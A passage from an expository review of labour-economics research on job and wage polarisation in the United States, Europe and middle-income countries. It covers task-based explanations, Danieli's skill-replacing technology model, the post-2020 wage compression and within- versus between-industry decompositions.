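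- **What to count.** Goos and colleagues counted occupations. Fernández-Macías counted occupations within sectors, so that a clerk in a bank and a clerk in a hospital hold different jobs.
- **How to rank it.** Goos and colleagues applied a single pay ranking to every country, based on British or average European wages. Fernández-Macías ranked jobs by each country's own wages.
- **Where to draw the lines.** Goos and colleagues used three groups of unequal size, and Fernández-Macías used five equal ones.

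Fernández-Macías's approach to ranking is better for testing whether Spain lost its own middle-paid jobs, but a single ranking is better for testing whether the same occupations declined everywhere, which is closer to what the task hypothesis predicts. Goos and colleagues reported that their results did not depend on the sectors they had dropped, on counting hours instead of people, or on starting in a recession and ending in a boom, but none of these checks tested the choice of ranking or groups.

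In *The Polarization Myth* (2019), the sociologists Daniel Oesch and Giorgio Piccitto questioned whether occupations should be ranked by pay. They studied Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2015, included farm workers, civil servants and the self-employed, and ranked occupations separately by earnings, education, prestige and job satisfaction. Employment in Germany, Spain and Sweden upgraded on every measure. In the United Kingdom, it polarised by earnings but upgraded on the other three. Oesch and Piccitto's later summary, *Are intermediate jobs disappearing?*, reports that the best jobs grew from 20 percent of employment in the early 1990s to 30 percent in 2015.

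Oesch and Piccitto argue that pay and skill diverge in the jobs that are declining and growing. Car assemblers need modest schooling but often earn middling wages because they work in factories with expensive equipment and strong unions. Care and social service jobs tend to require more education than their pay suggests. When assembly jobs disappear and care jobs multiply, ranking jobs by pay therefore shows more polarisation than ranking them by education. They add that much routine work, such as filing or operating a till, was never mid-skilled.

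Researchers who report occupational upgrading and those who report polarisation both find that clerical and production work declined. They disagree about how the lowest-paid jobs fared and whether to describe the result as a hollowed-out middle. *Upgrading or polarization?*, a study of Britain, Germany, Spain and Switzerland from 1990 to 2008, found massive upgrading, with the strongest growth among managers and professionals. It also found that clerks and production workers lost ground relative to low-paid service workers, which Goos and colleagues would call polarisation.

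In later European data, the pattern of job growth varies by period. Torrejón Pérez and colleagues found that, across eight EU countries, upgrading was the most common pattern from 1997 to 2007, although Germany and France polarised. The financial crisis of 2008 to 2010 destroyed mainly middle-paid jobs, many in construction and manufacturing. From 2011 to 2019, Germany, Sweden and Romania upgraded or came close to it, while the Czech Republic, France, Ireland, Italy and Spain came closer to polarising. Private services added jobs mainly at the two ends of the pay scale, whereas public services added better-paid ones. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2021, the pandemic cut low-paid jobs most. The number of well-paid jobs grew throughout.

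Morris and Oesch (2025) considered much about the nature, extent and timing of Europe's shift still unclear. Studies of regions within countries have not settled the matter either, and Oesch, Morris and Westenberger (2025) describe those studies' findings as divergent.

### The end of American polarisation

In the United States, employment growth no longer follows a U shape across pay levels. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) divides occupations into three pay groups and tracks their shares of employment. Between 2000 and 2010, the low-paid and high-paid groups made large gains at the expense of the middle. The 2000 census already used the new occupational codes, so the revision that distorts the count for the 1990s does not affect this comparison. Hunt and Nunn also found clear polarisation in the 2000s, making that decade the best-supported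 period of American polarisation.

Polarisation weakened between 2010 and 2016 and then stopped. From 2016 to 2022 the low-paid and middle-paid groups each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, and the high-paid group gained slightly more than 4. Deming and colleagues found similar results in monthly survey data that run to April 2024.

Middle-wage jobs continued to shrink, but low-paid service jobs, which had grown quickly in the 2000s, stalled early in the 2010s. This happened in all five categories that Deming and colleagues examined: health support, protective services, food service, cleaning and personal care. Food service and personal care then fell sharply in the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024. Only health support now has a clearly larger share of employment than it did twenty years ago.

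Deming and colleagues attribute the stall mainly to rising wages for low-paid work and a shortage of workers. Higher wages could also lead firms to automate simple jobs, as in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model. Deming and colleagues mention self-service checkouts as a possible example. Large language models cannot have started the change, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

Office and administrative support, the classic routine office work, shrank as a share of employment by 12 percent in the decade to 2012 and by 22 percent in the decade to 2022. Retail sales jobs also declined. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, and computer occupations made up about 60 percent of that growth.

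These shifts are modest by historical standards. To measure the pace of change, Deming and colleagues divided all jobs into 20 groups and added up the changes in their shares over each decade, counting losses and gains alike. The years from 1940 to 1970 were the most turbulent since 1880. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's fell from 15 percent to 8 percent as cars replaced railways. The period from 1990 to 2017, when most of the research on polarisation appeared, was the calmest on record.

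### Middle-income countries

Evidence from poorer countries is thinner and more mixed. *Job polarization* (2026), a study of Türkiye, ranked occupations by pay and found that employment shares rose in the lowest and highest tenths between 2012 and 2022 and fell from the second tenth to the sixth. The comparison starts in 2012 because a new classification that year added nearly a million service jobs. Women accounted for much of the growth at both ends, as more graduated and entered the professions while others took low-paid service work. The study links the decline in the middle to computers, as well as to education and women's employment. It also reviews research on other countries, which found signs of polarisation in Brazil, Mexico and India but no clear polarisation across Latin America's six largest economies. In China, the share of routine manual work fell by 25 percentage points between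 1990 and 2015.

### What the counts can show about cause

A U-shaped chart is evidence against skill-biased technological change, but several forces besides automation can produce a U. Offshoring also removes factory and clerical jobs, and when rich households spend more on restaurants and cleaners, they add jobs at the bottom. Migrants can fill these jobs. Oesch and Piccitto cite Wright and Dwyer's finding that Hispanic immigrants filled two-thirds of the jobs created in the bottom tier of the American labour market in the 1990s.

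The counts are also net totals. If the number of clerks falls by 100,000, some may have lost their jobs, some may have retired without being replaced, and some may do much the same work under a new title. Deming and colleagues suspect that inflated job titles explain part of the growth in managers. A flat total can also hide movement. According to Hunt and Nunn, the share of Americans in low-paid occupations was stable before 2002 because men replaced the women who were leaving those occupations.

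Goos and colleagues extended the analysis in 2009 by testing which features of an occupation predicted its growth. An occupation's hours grew about 0.7 percent a year more slowly for each additional standard deviation of routine work, and about 1 percent faster for each additional standard deviation of abstract work. Neither workers' education nor the risk of offshoring had a significant effect after controlling for the task measures. The link with routine tasks did not differ detectably between countries, as one would expect if they all had access to the same technology.

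This supports the routine-task hypothesis, but it is a correlation across 21 broad occupations. Clerks and machine operators did some of the most routine work, and their jobs were also among those that firms most often moved abroad.

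## Whether pay polarised along with employment

If computers reduced demand for middle-wage workers such as clerks and machine operators, their relative pay should have fallen along with their employment. In the United States, middle wages did fall relative to high and low wages, but only from the late 1980s until about 2000. Middle-wage occupations were losing employment before that period and kept losing it afterwards.

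### American wages since 1979

The wage changes in the table come from *High-end wages grew twice as fast as low- and middle-wages since 1979*, a chart by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The ratios are calculated from those changes.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 50/10 ratio | 90/50 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1979** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **1987** | −16.2% | +1.4% | +8.2% | 121 | 107 |
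| **1996** | −14.4% | −1.3% | +11.8% | 115 | 113 |

*Change in real hourly wages since 1979; ratios indexed to 1979 = 100.*

Up to 1987 the lowest wages fell sharply, and the gap below the median widened far more than the gap above it. Between 1987 and 1996 wages polarised, as the 90/50 ratio kept rising while the 50/10 ratio fell. The real wage of the low-paid rose by only about 2 percent over those nine years, and the gap below the median narrowed mainly because the median fell by nearly 3 percent.

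*Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality* (Danieli, 2026) traces both ratios into the early 2010s. The top gap kept widening, but the bottom gap stopped narrowing around 2000 and later widened. This timing is hard to reconcile with the task view, because routine employment kept falling after 2000.

In the simplest task models, cheaper computing lowers every routine worker's pay by the same proportion. Routine workers were spread roughly evenly across the bottom half of the wage distribution, so this should have reduced low wages about as much as middle ones.

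Average pay in routine occupations also fell only modestly, although employment in them fell a great deal. Part of the reason could be that the lowest-paid workers left, which would raise the average. Even so, economists who broke down the changes in the wage distribution found that routine pay fell too little to account for wage polarisation.

### The case against occupations as the cause

In *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) concluded that shifts between occupations could not have produced the changes in wages, but took no position on whether jobs had polarised. They published the argument a month later as *Don't Blame the Robots*.

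Part of their case is that the timing fits poorly. Middle-wage occupations had been losing employment share since at least 1959, including in years when wage inequality was stable, and after 1979 they lost it at a steady rate of about 4.5 percentage points per decade. A steady decline does not explain well why the bottom gap rose sharply after 1979 and began to shrink around 1987.

They also checked each step of the mechanism. Technology is supposed to change employment in an occupation, which changes the occupation's pay, which changes the overall distribution of wages. Comparing decades, Mishel and colleagues found little or no connection between an occupation's employment growth and its wage growth, or between changes in occupational wages and changes in overall wages. In the household survey they used, low-paid occupations gained employment share in the 1980s, the 1990s and the 2000s,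 but the lowest wages gained on the middle only in the 1990s. (Census records, unlike this survey, show the lowest-skilled occupations losing share in the 1980s.)

Low-paid service jobs drew particular scrutiny because Autor and Dorn had argued that rising demand for them lifted both employment and pay at the bottom. Excluding police and firefighters, these jobs made up less than 13 percent of employment in 2007, up only 2.1 percentage points from 1979. Nearly all their wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their employment share was flat, and their wages were falling in the 2000s, when most of their employment growth occurred.

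This weakens the idea that demand for cleaners and waiters raised their pay. It is less of a problem for the claim that machines displaced clerks, who may have crowded into service work and held down pay there in the 2000s. But if the task view allows low pay to rise or fall, the wage polarisation of the 1990s is little evidence for it. Autor came to accept that job polarisation need not bring wage polarisation, and Mishel applauded the change in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*.

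The article also reports that Autor, like Mishel and colleagues, found no job polarisation in the 2000s. Mishel and colleagues counted jobs up to 2007 and found employment growing at the bottom but not at the top, whereas Deming and colleagues counted up to 2010 and found growth at both ends.

Like Hunt and Nunn, Mishel and colleagues found that much of the growth in wage inequality occurred among people in the same occupation. One later line of research therefore looked for the effects of automation in the pay of demographic groups, and another looked for them in the spread of pay within routine jobs.

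### Comparing groups of workers

When a machinist loses a factory job and becomes a security guard, average wages by occupation do not show the pay cut, because the worker is counted among machinists before the move and among guards after it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, avoided this problem by comparing groups of workers defined by characteristics such as age, sex and education, which do not change when a person changes jobs.

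Under their measure of exposure, a group lost many tasks to automation if its members specialised in routine work in industries that automated quickly. As a simplified example, suppose machines take over a fifth of the routine work in car plants and none in hospitals. A group that earned half its pay from routine jobs in car plants loses 10 percent of its tasks, while a group that earned a tenth of its pay from those jobs loses 2 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo then asked whether wages grew more slowly in the groups that lost more tasks.

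Wages fell in relative terms for the groups most exposed to automation, and these declines account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. The wage structure here means pay differences between groups, so the figure leaves out growing inequality within them, for example among men of the same age and schooling. The groups that lost the most tasks also worked in factories that faced foreign competition and declining unions. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the relationship between task loss and wage decline holds when they control for the decline of unions, but this kind of comparison cannot rule out every other force that affected the same people.

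Acemoglu and Restrepo's later paper on jobs that pay a premium also examines differences within groups. It divides American workers into 500 groups and attributes 52 percent of the increase in inequality between them from 1980 to 2016 to automation. Lost tasks account for 42 percentage points of this, and lost premium jobs for the other 10. They identified premium jobs by higher pay than similar workers receive elsewhere, large pay cuts for people who lose them, and low quit rates. Groups more exposed to automation moved out of these jobs faster than other groups. On average, the jobs they lost had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

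Within an exposed group, automation reduced wages most between the group's own 70th and 95th percentiles. The best-paid machine operators without a degree are often near the middle of the national wage distribution, so these losses can lower middle wages without lowering the pay of every routine worker. They could also explain why wage inequality among Americans without a degree stopped growing and then fell from the 1990s, while inequality among graduates kept rising.

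### Machines that replace skill

Danieli also argues that the best-paid routine workers lost most, but he attributes this to technology making their skill less useful in their jobs. Cashiers no longer need arithmetic because the till does it. Office staff no longer need to memorise procedures or customers' details, and factory workers rarely need physical strength.

In Danieli's model each worker has a level of skill, θ, and can work in a manual, routine or abstract occupation. The hourly wage is

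w_j(θ) = p_j · φ_j(θ)

where φ_j(θ) is how much a worker with skill θ produces in occupation j, and p_j is the price of that product. An increase in skill raises output least in manual work, more in routine work and most in abstract work. The least skilled people therefore choose manual jobs, those in the middle choose routine jobs and the most skilled choose abstract ones.

New technology raises every routine worker's output, but not necessarily by the same percentage. The technology is skill-neutral if the percentage is the same for all, as in the simplest task models, and skill-replacing if it is smaller for more skilled workers. The extra output lowers the price of routine products, so a routine worker's wage can fall even though the worker produces more.

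Suppose three clerks earn 10, 14 and 20 an hour, and the best of them could earn 18 as an office manager. A skill-neutral technology that cuts routine pay by 10 percent would leave them with 9, 12.60 and 18. Suppose instead that new software does the calculations and stores the customers' details, and the clerks' pay becomes 12, 14 and 17. Average pay falls by about 2 percent, but the best clerk's pay falls by 15 percent, and that clerk would now earn more as a manager.

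The best clerks and workers like them tended to earn wages near the national median in the 1980s. A fall in their pay therefore polarises wages by widening the gap between high earners and the median and narrowing the gap between the median and low earners.

The effect changes as the technology advances. Once skill earns less in routine jobs than in manual ones, middle-skilled workers leave or avoid routine work and the least skilled take it up. Further automation pushes down wages at the bottom, which can raise the 50/10 ratio again, though not necessarily, because pay among the remaining routine workers is still becoming more equal. Routine employment falls throughout, which would explain how it could keep falling after wages had stopped polarising.

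### Following the same workers

To test this, Danieli used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families for decades, for the years 1980 to 2017. Economists often give each worker in such data a fixed number that stands for lasting differences in earning ability. Danieli let the value of that ability vary between occupations and years:

log w_ijt = λ_jt + α_jt · θ_i + β_jt · X_it + u_ijt

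Here w is the hourly wage of worker i in occupational category j in year t, λ is the category's general pay level and θ is the worker's skill. X controls for experience and u is the residual. The important term is α, the return to skill. If α halves, a difference in skill that used to raise a clerk's log wage by 0.2 raises it by 0.1.

The trend in α within routine work depends almost entirely on people who stay in that work, so the departure of the best clerks cannot by itself make α fall. Each person's θ is estimated from only a few wage observations and is very noisy. Danieli therefore used years of schooling as an instrument, which in effect averages out the noise across people with the same education.

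The return to skill in routine occupations fell by about half between 1987 and 2017. It fell much less in abstract occupations than in routine ones, and hardly changed in manual occupations. Danieli also split the workforce into finer categories and found that office, production, machine-operating and sales jobs had the lowest returns by 2011.

The average skill of people in routine jobs fell too. They were about as skilled as the average worker in the early 1980s, but by 2015 they were on average less skilled than manual workers. Most of the change came from new recruits. Almost half of middle-skilled people who entered work in the early 1980s took routine jobs, compared with about a third after 2010. Routine workers still earned more than manual workers on average, partly because they had more experience.

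Some of the dates fit better than others. The return to skill began to fall when the bottom wage gap began to narrow, and it dropped below the return in manual jobs during the 1990s. But the average skill of routine workers did not fall below that of manual workers until 2015, long after the gap had stopped narrowing. Danieli's stronger evidence for the turning point is the position of routine workers in the wage distribution. Between 1990 and 2000, routine work declined mostly among people above the 40th percentile, which left fewer middle earners for further automation to affect.

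The test assumes that schooling is related to wages only through the single skill θ, once the other terms are held constant. If schooling also develops social skills that employers reward separately, a change in the value of those skills could distort the result. Danieli calculates that even a large bias of this kind would not substantially change the trend in routine work. He also allows people to have different skills in different occupations and gets similar results.

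The fall in α could partly reflect lost pay premiums instead of a lower return to skill. Danieli responds that people who earned well in one category of work tended to earn well after moving to another, which they would not do if their old wage had been mostly a premium. That is reasonable evidence, but his categories are broad. A machinist who moves from a well-paid job at a unionised plant to a badly paid one elsewhere stays in routine work, so the lost premium could still show up as a lower return to skill.

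### How much of the wage trend this explains

Danieli measured the size of the effect with skewness, which describes how lopsided a distribution is. For log wages Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

skewness = E[((Y − μ)/σ)³]

where E means the average over all workers. Cubing keeps the sign, so wages far above the mean raise the figure and wages far below it lower it. In a typical wage distribution, skewness increases when pay at both ends grows faster than pay in the middle. It rose in the United States from the late 1980s to the early 2000s, the same years in which wages polarised.

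Once Y is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, skewness splits exactly into three parts:

skewness = (average skewness within occupations) + (skewness of occupational averages) + 3 · Cov(occupation's average, occupation's variance)

If automation cut all routine wages by the same percentage, it would mainly change the middle term, because it would lower the average for routine occupations. The last term, which Danieli calls the correlation component, increases when pay becomes more equal in low-paid occupations or less equal in high-paid ones.

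| Component | 1992 | 2002 | Change | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within occupations | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 7% |
| Between occupations | −0.042 | −0.028 | 0.014 | 15% |
| Correlation | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.075 | 78% |
| **Total** | **0.095** | **0.190** | **0.095** | **100%** |

The correlation component produced 78 percent of the rise. When Danieli held each occupation's size and average pay at their 1992 levels and let only the spread of pay inside occupations change, this component rose by just as much. Earlier decompositions could not show this because they were based on the assumption that the spread of wages inside an occupation stays the same when people move between occupations, which is false if the best clerks are the ones who leave.

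Danieli also says that skill-replacing technology can explain 93 percent of the trend. This figure is better read as an upper limit, because it adds the correlation and between-occupation components and so includes everything connected with occupations. A skill-neutral technology would produce the between-occupation component, and about half of the rise in the correlation component came from growing inequality in high-paid occupations. In the model, pay in those occupations becomes less equal because less skilled workers join them, but higher demand for star lawyers or programmers would have the same effect.

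A higher minimum wage could also make pay more equal in low-paid occupations. Cashiers, who are low-paid, contributed more than any other occupation to the rise in the correlation component. Official classifications treat them as sales workers, and Danieli counts other sales workers as manual. He replies that a minimum wage should compress pay in all low-paid occupations, but the compression was much stronger in routine ones. Grouping workers by industry or education instead of occupation also leaves far more of the rise unexplained, which is evidence against causes that work mainly through industries, such as the decline of unions.

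Danieli dropped the highest and lowest 5 percent of wages because reporting errors are common there. He focused on 1992 to 2002 because the occupational codes changed on either side of those years. A rougher calculation for 1988 to 2012 gave a similar pattern up to 2002 and no trend afterwards. None of these results measure technology directly, so they are weaker evidence of why wages polarised than of where in the labour market it happened.

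### Other countries

Jobs polarised in much of Europe, but wages mostly did not follow the American pattern. In Britain, Goos and Manning found that the 90/50 and 50/10 wage gaps both widened while employment polarised. Danieli notes that studies of other rich countries have generally not found the American fluctuations in the bottom half of the wage distribution, even where routine employment declined similarly. Danieli and Or Cornfeld found similar movements in Israel, one of the few exceptions.

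He suggests that minimum wages and other institutions outweigh technology's effect on low pay in most rich countries, where they play a larger part than in the United States. This is plausible, since minimum wages are more closely related to inequality in the bottom half than in the top half. But the argument is awkward because it assumes that institutions are strong enough to hide the effect abroad but too weak to explain much of the American trend. A direct test would compare the return to skill in routine jobs across countries. If the technology is the same everywhere, that return should have fallen even where the 50/10 ratio did not.

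### The rise in low pay since 2020

In the United States, real wages grew by around 15 percent at the 10th percentile, 6 percent at the median and 7 percent at the 90th percentile between 2019 and 2024, according to Dube's *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*. The 10th percentile gained more in those five years than in the previous forty. The 50/10 ratio fell by about 8 percent over the period while the 90/50 ratio rose by about 1 percent. Wages therefore polarised again, though nearly all of the change was at the bottom.

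Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, attribute much of the rise in pay for low-paid workers to competition for workers. When jobs were plentiful, young people without a degree became quicker to leave badly paid employers, and most of the wage gains went to those who changed employer. That rise reversed around a third of the increase in the 90/10 ratio over the previous four decades.

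Growing demand for manual tasks is unlikely to have caused the rise in pay at the bottom, because pay rose after growth in low-paid service employment had stalled. In the 2000s, service employment grew while pay fell. Employment and wages at the bottom can evidently move in opposite directions for a decade, depending on how many people compete for the work.

The recent compression also had a different source from the polarisation of the 1990s. Roh and Wilmers, who used confidential government data on pay by occupation and employer, found that inequality fell over the past decade because pay differences between occupations narrowed, while inequality within jobs did not fall. Pay in low-wage jobs rose relative to pay in shrinking middle-earning occupations, and the extra pay from union, manufacturing and public-sector work eroded further. Middle-paid workers' pay therefore still fell relative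 to that of lower-paid workers, but the cause was not the narrowing of pay within routine occupations that Danieli found.

Wage growth for low-paid workers has since stopped. The Economic Policy Institute's *Wage growth stalled for low-wage workers in 2025* reports that real wages fell by 0.3 percent at the 10th percentile in 2025, but rose by 0.8 percent at the median and 0.4 percent at the 90th percentile. O'Trakoun (2026) uses weekly earnings data in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom* to show that earnings growth for the lowest-paid tenth fell below growth at the median in 2023 and was still below it in the third quarter of 2025. In payroll records, the highest earners made 4.9 times as much as the lowest in August 2023 and nearly 5.3 times as much two years later, according to ADP Research's *The pay gap is getting bigger*.

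Most of the earlier gain survives in hourly wages, however. Dube found in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that low-paid workers had kept their gains relative to middle-paid workers through November 2025. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* calculates that wages at both the 10th percentile and the median would be about 27 percent higher if they had kept pace with the 90th percentile since 1979. The 50/10 ratio in 2025 was therefore close to its 1979 level, while the 90/50 ratio was about 27 percent above its 1979 level.

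Dube expects the lowest-paid workers to be the most vulnerable if unemployment rises and hiring slows. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, wage growth in hotels and restaurants and in transport and warehousing was more than a percentage point lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

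## Comparing industries: how much happens inside each sector

When an insurance company replaces clerks with software, the share of routine jobs in its industry falls. The national share can also fall without any firm changing how it works, if factories shrink while care homes grow. Comparing industries shows how much each process contributed, and whether the industries that bought the most computers lost the most routine work.

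### Splitting the change in two

Let s_i be industry i's share of all jobs and r_i the routine share of jobs inside that industry. The change in the national routine share, ΔR, is then exactly

ΔR = Σ s̄_i · Δr_i + Σ r̄_i · Δs_i

where Δ means the change over the period, a bar means the average of the starting and final values, and Σ adds up all the industries. The left-hand sum is within-industry change and the right-hand sum is between-industry change. The table works through a hypothetical economy with two industries.

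| | Share of all jobs | Routine share inside | Within (points) | Between (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturing** | 40% → 30% | 60% → 50% | 0.35 × −10 = −3.5 | 0.55 × −10 = −5.5 |
| **Services** | 60% → 70% | 30% → 25% | 0.65 × −5 = −3.25 | 0.275 × 10 = +2.75 |
| **Economy** | 100% | 42% → 32.5% | **−6.75** | **−2.75** |

The national routine share falls by 9.5 points, of which 6.75 are within industries and 2.75 between them.

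Job losses can be concentrated in one industry even when the within-industry part is large. In this example, routine factory workers fall from 24 to 15 percent of all jobs, while routine service workers fall only from 18 to 17.5 percent. Nearly all the lost routine employment is in manufacturing, partly because routine jobs become a smaller share of factory jobs and partly because manufacturing shrinks.

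### How the split comes out

In most estimates, the larger part of the change happened inside industries. Breemersch, Damijan and Konings (2017), in *What Drives Labor Market Polarization in Advanced Countries?*, added the employment shares of low-paid and high-paid occupations, a total that rises as the share of middle-paid occupations shrinks. Between 1997 and 2007 this total rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points in 19 European countries, and about a third of the rise came from shifts between industries.

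In *Job polarization in Italy*, Intraligi, Vittori and Ricci (2021) found a smaller role for employment shifts between industries. They classed the occupations with the highest routine scores as routine. These occupations accounted for about a third of private jobs outside farming in 2004, and their share had fallen by 13.4 percentage points by 2019. Almost none of this fall came from employment moving between provinces, and only about 20 percent of the fall inside provinces came from employment moving between industries.

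That is surprising, because manufacturing was Italy's most routine industry and its share of jobs fell from 37 percent to 27 percent. In the national figures, manufacturing's smaller share removed about 5.5 points of routine employment, but the growing industries added back about 3.6 because they also had routine jobs. Almost half of that gain came from services to people and businesses, where 40 percent of the jobs were routine in 2004.

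In *Job Polarization and Structural Change* (2016), Bárány and Siegel's estimate for the United States depends heavily on how finely they divide the economy. The paper also reports that Goos and colleagues found roughly equal within-industry and between-industry parts in the 2014 version of their European study.

| Study | Place and period | Total change (points) | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
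| Breemersch and colleagues | 19 European countries, 1997–2007 | +6.3, low- and high-paid jobs | 68% | 32% |
| Goos and colleagues | 16 European countries, 1993–2010 | | about half | about half |
| Intraligi and colleagues | Italy, 2004–2019 | −13.2, routine jobs inside provinces | 80% | 19% |
| Bárány and Siegel, 3 sectors | United States, 1960–2007 | −19.1, routine jobs | 67% | 33% |
| Bárány and Siegel, 11 industries | United States, 1960–2007 | −19.1, routine jobs | 48% | 52% |

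*The Italian parts do not add up to 100 percent because that study weights by starting values, which leaves a small remainder.*

If banks grow while telephone companies shrink, a calculation with three sectors counts this as a change within high-skilled services, while one with eleven industries counts it as a shift between industries. The studies also cover different periods and define the shrinking jobs differently, so comparing Italy's 19 percent with the American 52 percent reveals little about how the two economies differ.

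Change within an industry can come from shifts between firms. *The March of the Techies*, a study of French private employers from 1994 to 2007, found that jobs polarised inside firms but that most of the polarisation came from changes in the mix of firms. Routine workers' share of an industry's jobs can fall because firms that employ few of them expand, even if no firm replaces its own staff.

### Which industries changed most

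The European and Italian studies agree fairly well on which industries changed most and least.

| Industry | Low- and high-paid share of jobs, Europe, 1997 → 2007 | Routine share of jobs, Italy, 2004 → 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 54% → 64% | 30.7% → 17.1% |
| Business services | 71% → 78% | 40.5% → 23.1% |
| Manufacturing | 32% → 37% | 54.4% → 43.0% |
| Wholesale and retail | 67% → 71% | 28.3% → 14.3% |
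| Transport and communications | 33% → 37% | 31.3% → 21.9% |
| Construction | 25% → 27% | 14.1% → 11.0% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 91% → 91% | 6.6% → 4.2% |

*The Italian figures for business services include services to people, and the European ones include real estate.*

Hotels and restaurants had few routine or middle-paid jobs to lose. Construction is more informative because three-quarters of its European jobs were middle-paid, a larger share than in any other industry, yet it hardly polarised. Few construction jobs were routine by the Italian measure, so the contrast with finance suggests that jobs were at risk more because they were routine than because they were middle-paid.

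*Interindustry Wage Differentials, Technology Adoption, and Job Polarization* (Shim and Yang, 2014) found large falls in the routine share in US manufacturing, communications and business services between 1980 and 2009, and much smaller falls in transport and retail.

Manufacturing contributed more than any other industry to within-industry polarisation in Europe, about 1.1 of the 4.3 points, because it employed a quarter of all workers. High-paid jobs grew as a share of manufacturing employment, but low-paid jobs did not.

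Much the same is true of European industries as a whole. Adding up the contributions that Breemersch and colleagues list for each industry gives this result:

| | Within industries | Between industries |
|---|---|---|
| **High-paid jobs** | +3.6 points | +0.6 points |
| **Low-paid jobs** | +0.7 points | +1.4 points |

The share of high-paid jobs rose mainly within industries, whereas two-thirds of the growth in low-paid jobs came from the expansion of industries that employ many low-paid workers, such as hotels, shops and business services. In eight of the 19 countries, the share of low-paid jobs within industries fell. The average European industry was therefore closer to upgrading than to polarising. This is consistent with the task view, because in Autor and Dorn's model computers displace routine workers in one industry while low-paid work grows in another.

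### Why manufacturing polarised faster than services in America

In *Horizontal and Vertical Polarization*, Lee and Shin (2017) compared American manufacturing, including mining and construction, with all services between 1980 and 2010. Jobs polarised in both sectors, but faster in manufacturing. Lee and Shin attribute the difference to manufacturing's greater reliance on middle-skill tasks, where they argue technology improved fastest.

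Suppose a factory and an office each employ 100 people, and 60 of the factory's workers and 30 of the office's do middle-skill tasks. New machines let each middle-skill worker produce 20 percent more, and neither workplace can substitute middle-skill work for other tasks. For the same output, the factory now needs 50 middle-skill workers and the office 25. Their share of staff falls from 60 to 55.6 percent in the factory and from 30 to 26.3 percent in the office, a slightly larger fall in the factory.

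The factory also needs 10 percent less labour in total, while the office needs 5 percent less. The factory would have to sell 11 percent more to keep 100 people employed. If lower prices do not raise sales that much, manufacturing's share of employment falls. A technology that affects only certain tasks can therefore cause between-industry change as well as within-industry change.

Lee and Shin treat managers as a separate group because managers organise the other tasks. Managers' share of employment rose mainly in manufacturing, which had relied on them less, and hardly at all in services. Across the economy, managers earned 45 percent more than other workers in 1980 and 90 percent more in 2010.

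Their model accounts for almost all the changes in American occupations and sectors since 1980 by assuming that technological progress differs only between tasks. The close fit is limited evidence for the model, because they inferred the rates of progress from the changes in occupations. Better evidence comes from comparing those rates with separate descriptions of each job, which shows that progress was fastest in repetitive manual work with little personal contact, as the task view predicts.

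High wages may also have led some industries to automate sooner. Pay for similar workers can vary widely between industries. In 1984, for example, Americans in petroleum refining earned about 40 percent more than comparable workers in leather tanning. Shim and Yang argue that firms that cannot easily cut such premiums save money by replacing workers, and that routine workers are the easiest to replace.

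In their data, an industry with a 10 percent higher wage premium in 1980 had annual routine employment growth about 0.4 percentage points lower over the next three decades. Its information technology per worker also grew faster. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that firms target jobs with a pay premium. Part of the difference between industries could therefore reflect what their workers cost rather than how routine their work was.

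### Did industries with more computers change more?

If computers caused the change within industries, that change should be largest where firms adopted computers fastest. Autor and colleagues tested this in 2003 by scoring the tasks in each American industry's jobs from 1960 to 1998. Routine work increased in the 1960s, then declined faster with each decade, mostly within industries.

They compared these changes with how much the share of each industry's workers using a computer grew between 1984 and 1997. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the shift from routine tasks to analysis and communication was concentrated in the industries that computerised rapidly. In the 1960s, when few workplaces had computers, the same industries did not differ significantly from the rest. This makes it less likely that these industries were already moving away from routine work for some other reason.

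Growth in computer use can statistically account for the entire within-industry decline in routine tasks in the 1990s. An industry with no such growth would be expected to have had no decline. But the computer figures for 1984 to 1997 are a rough guide to what firms bought in the 1970s, and the result partly depends on how the tasks are scored. With broader scores, the link between computers and routine cognitive work is statistically significant only in the 1990s.

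Education could not explain the shift, because tasks changed among workers at every level of schooling. They also changed within occupations. A secretary who stops typing letters and starts organising events keeps the same job title, so comparing occupations does not capture the change. Changes within occupations produced almost half of the increase in demand for graduates that Autor and colleagues attribute to changing tasks.

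The economists Guy Michaels, Ashwini Natraj and John Van Reenen looked at education instead of tasks. According to Shim and Yang, the three economists found that industries with faster growth in information technology shifted more of their wage bill from middle-educated to highly educated workers. A group's share of the wage bill can fall because firms employ fewer of its members or pay them less. Education is also an imperfect guide to the tasks workers do. When Shim and Yang grouped American workers by schooling, they found no polarisation of employment.

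Breemersch and colleagues found that in European manufacturing, a 10 percent increase in information and communications technology per hour worked raised the number of high-paid workers relative to middle-paid ones by about 1.3 percent. On average, this effect explains a third of the relative growth of high-paid jobs. The average excludes Hungary, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands, where the predicted growth was about twice the actual growth.

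The technology had no detectable effect on low-paid jobs relative to middle-paid ones. Outside manufacturing, industries with more of it polarised more at both ends, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for each country's year-to-year changes. They compared only seven broad non-manufacturing industries, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

### An older shift from factories to services

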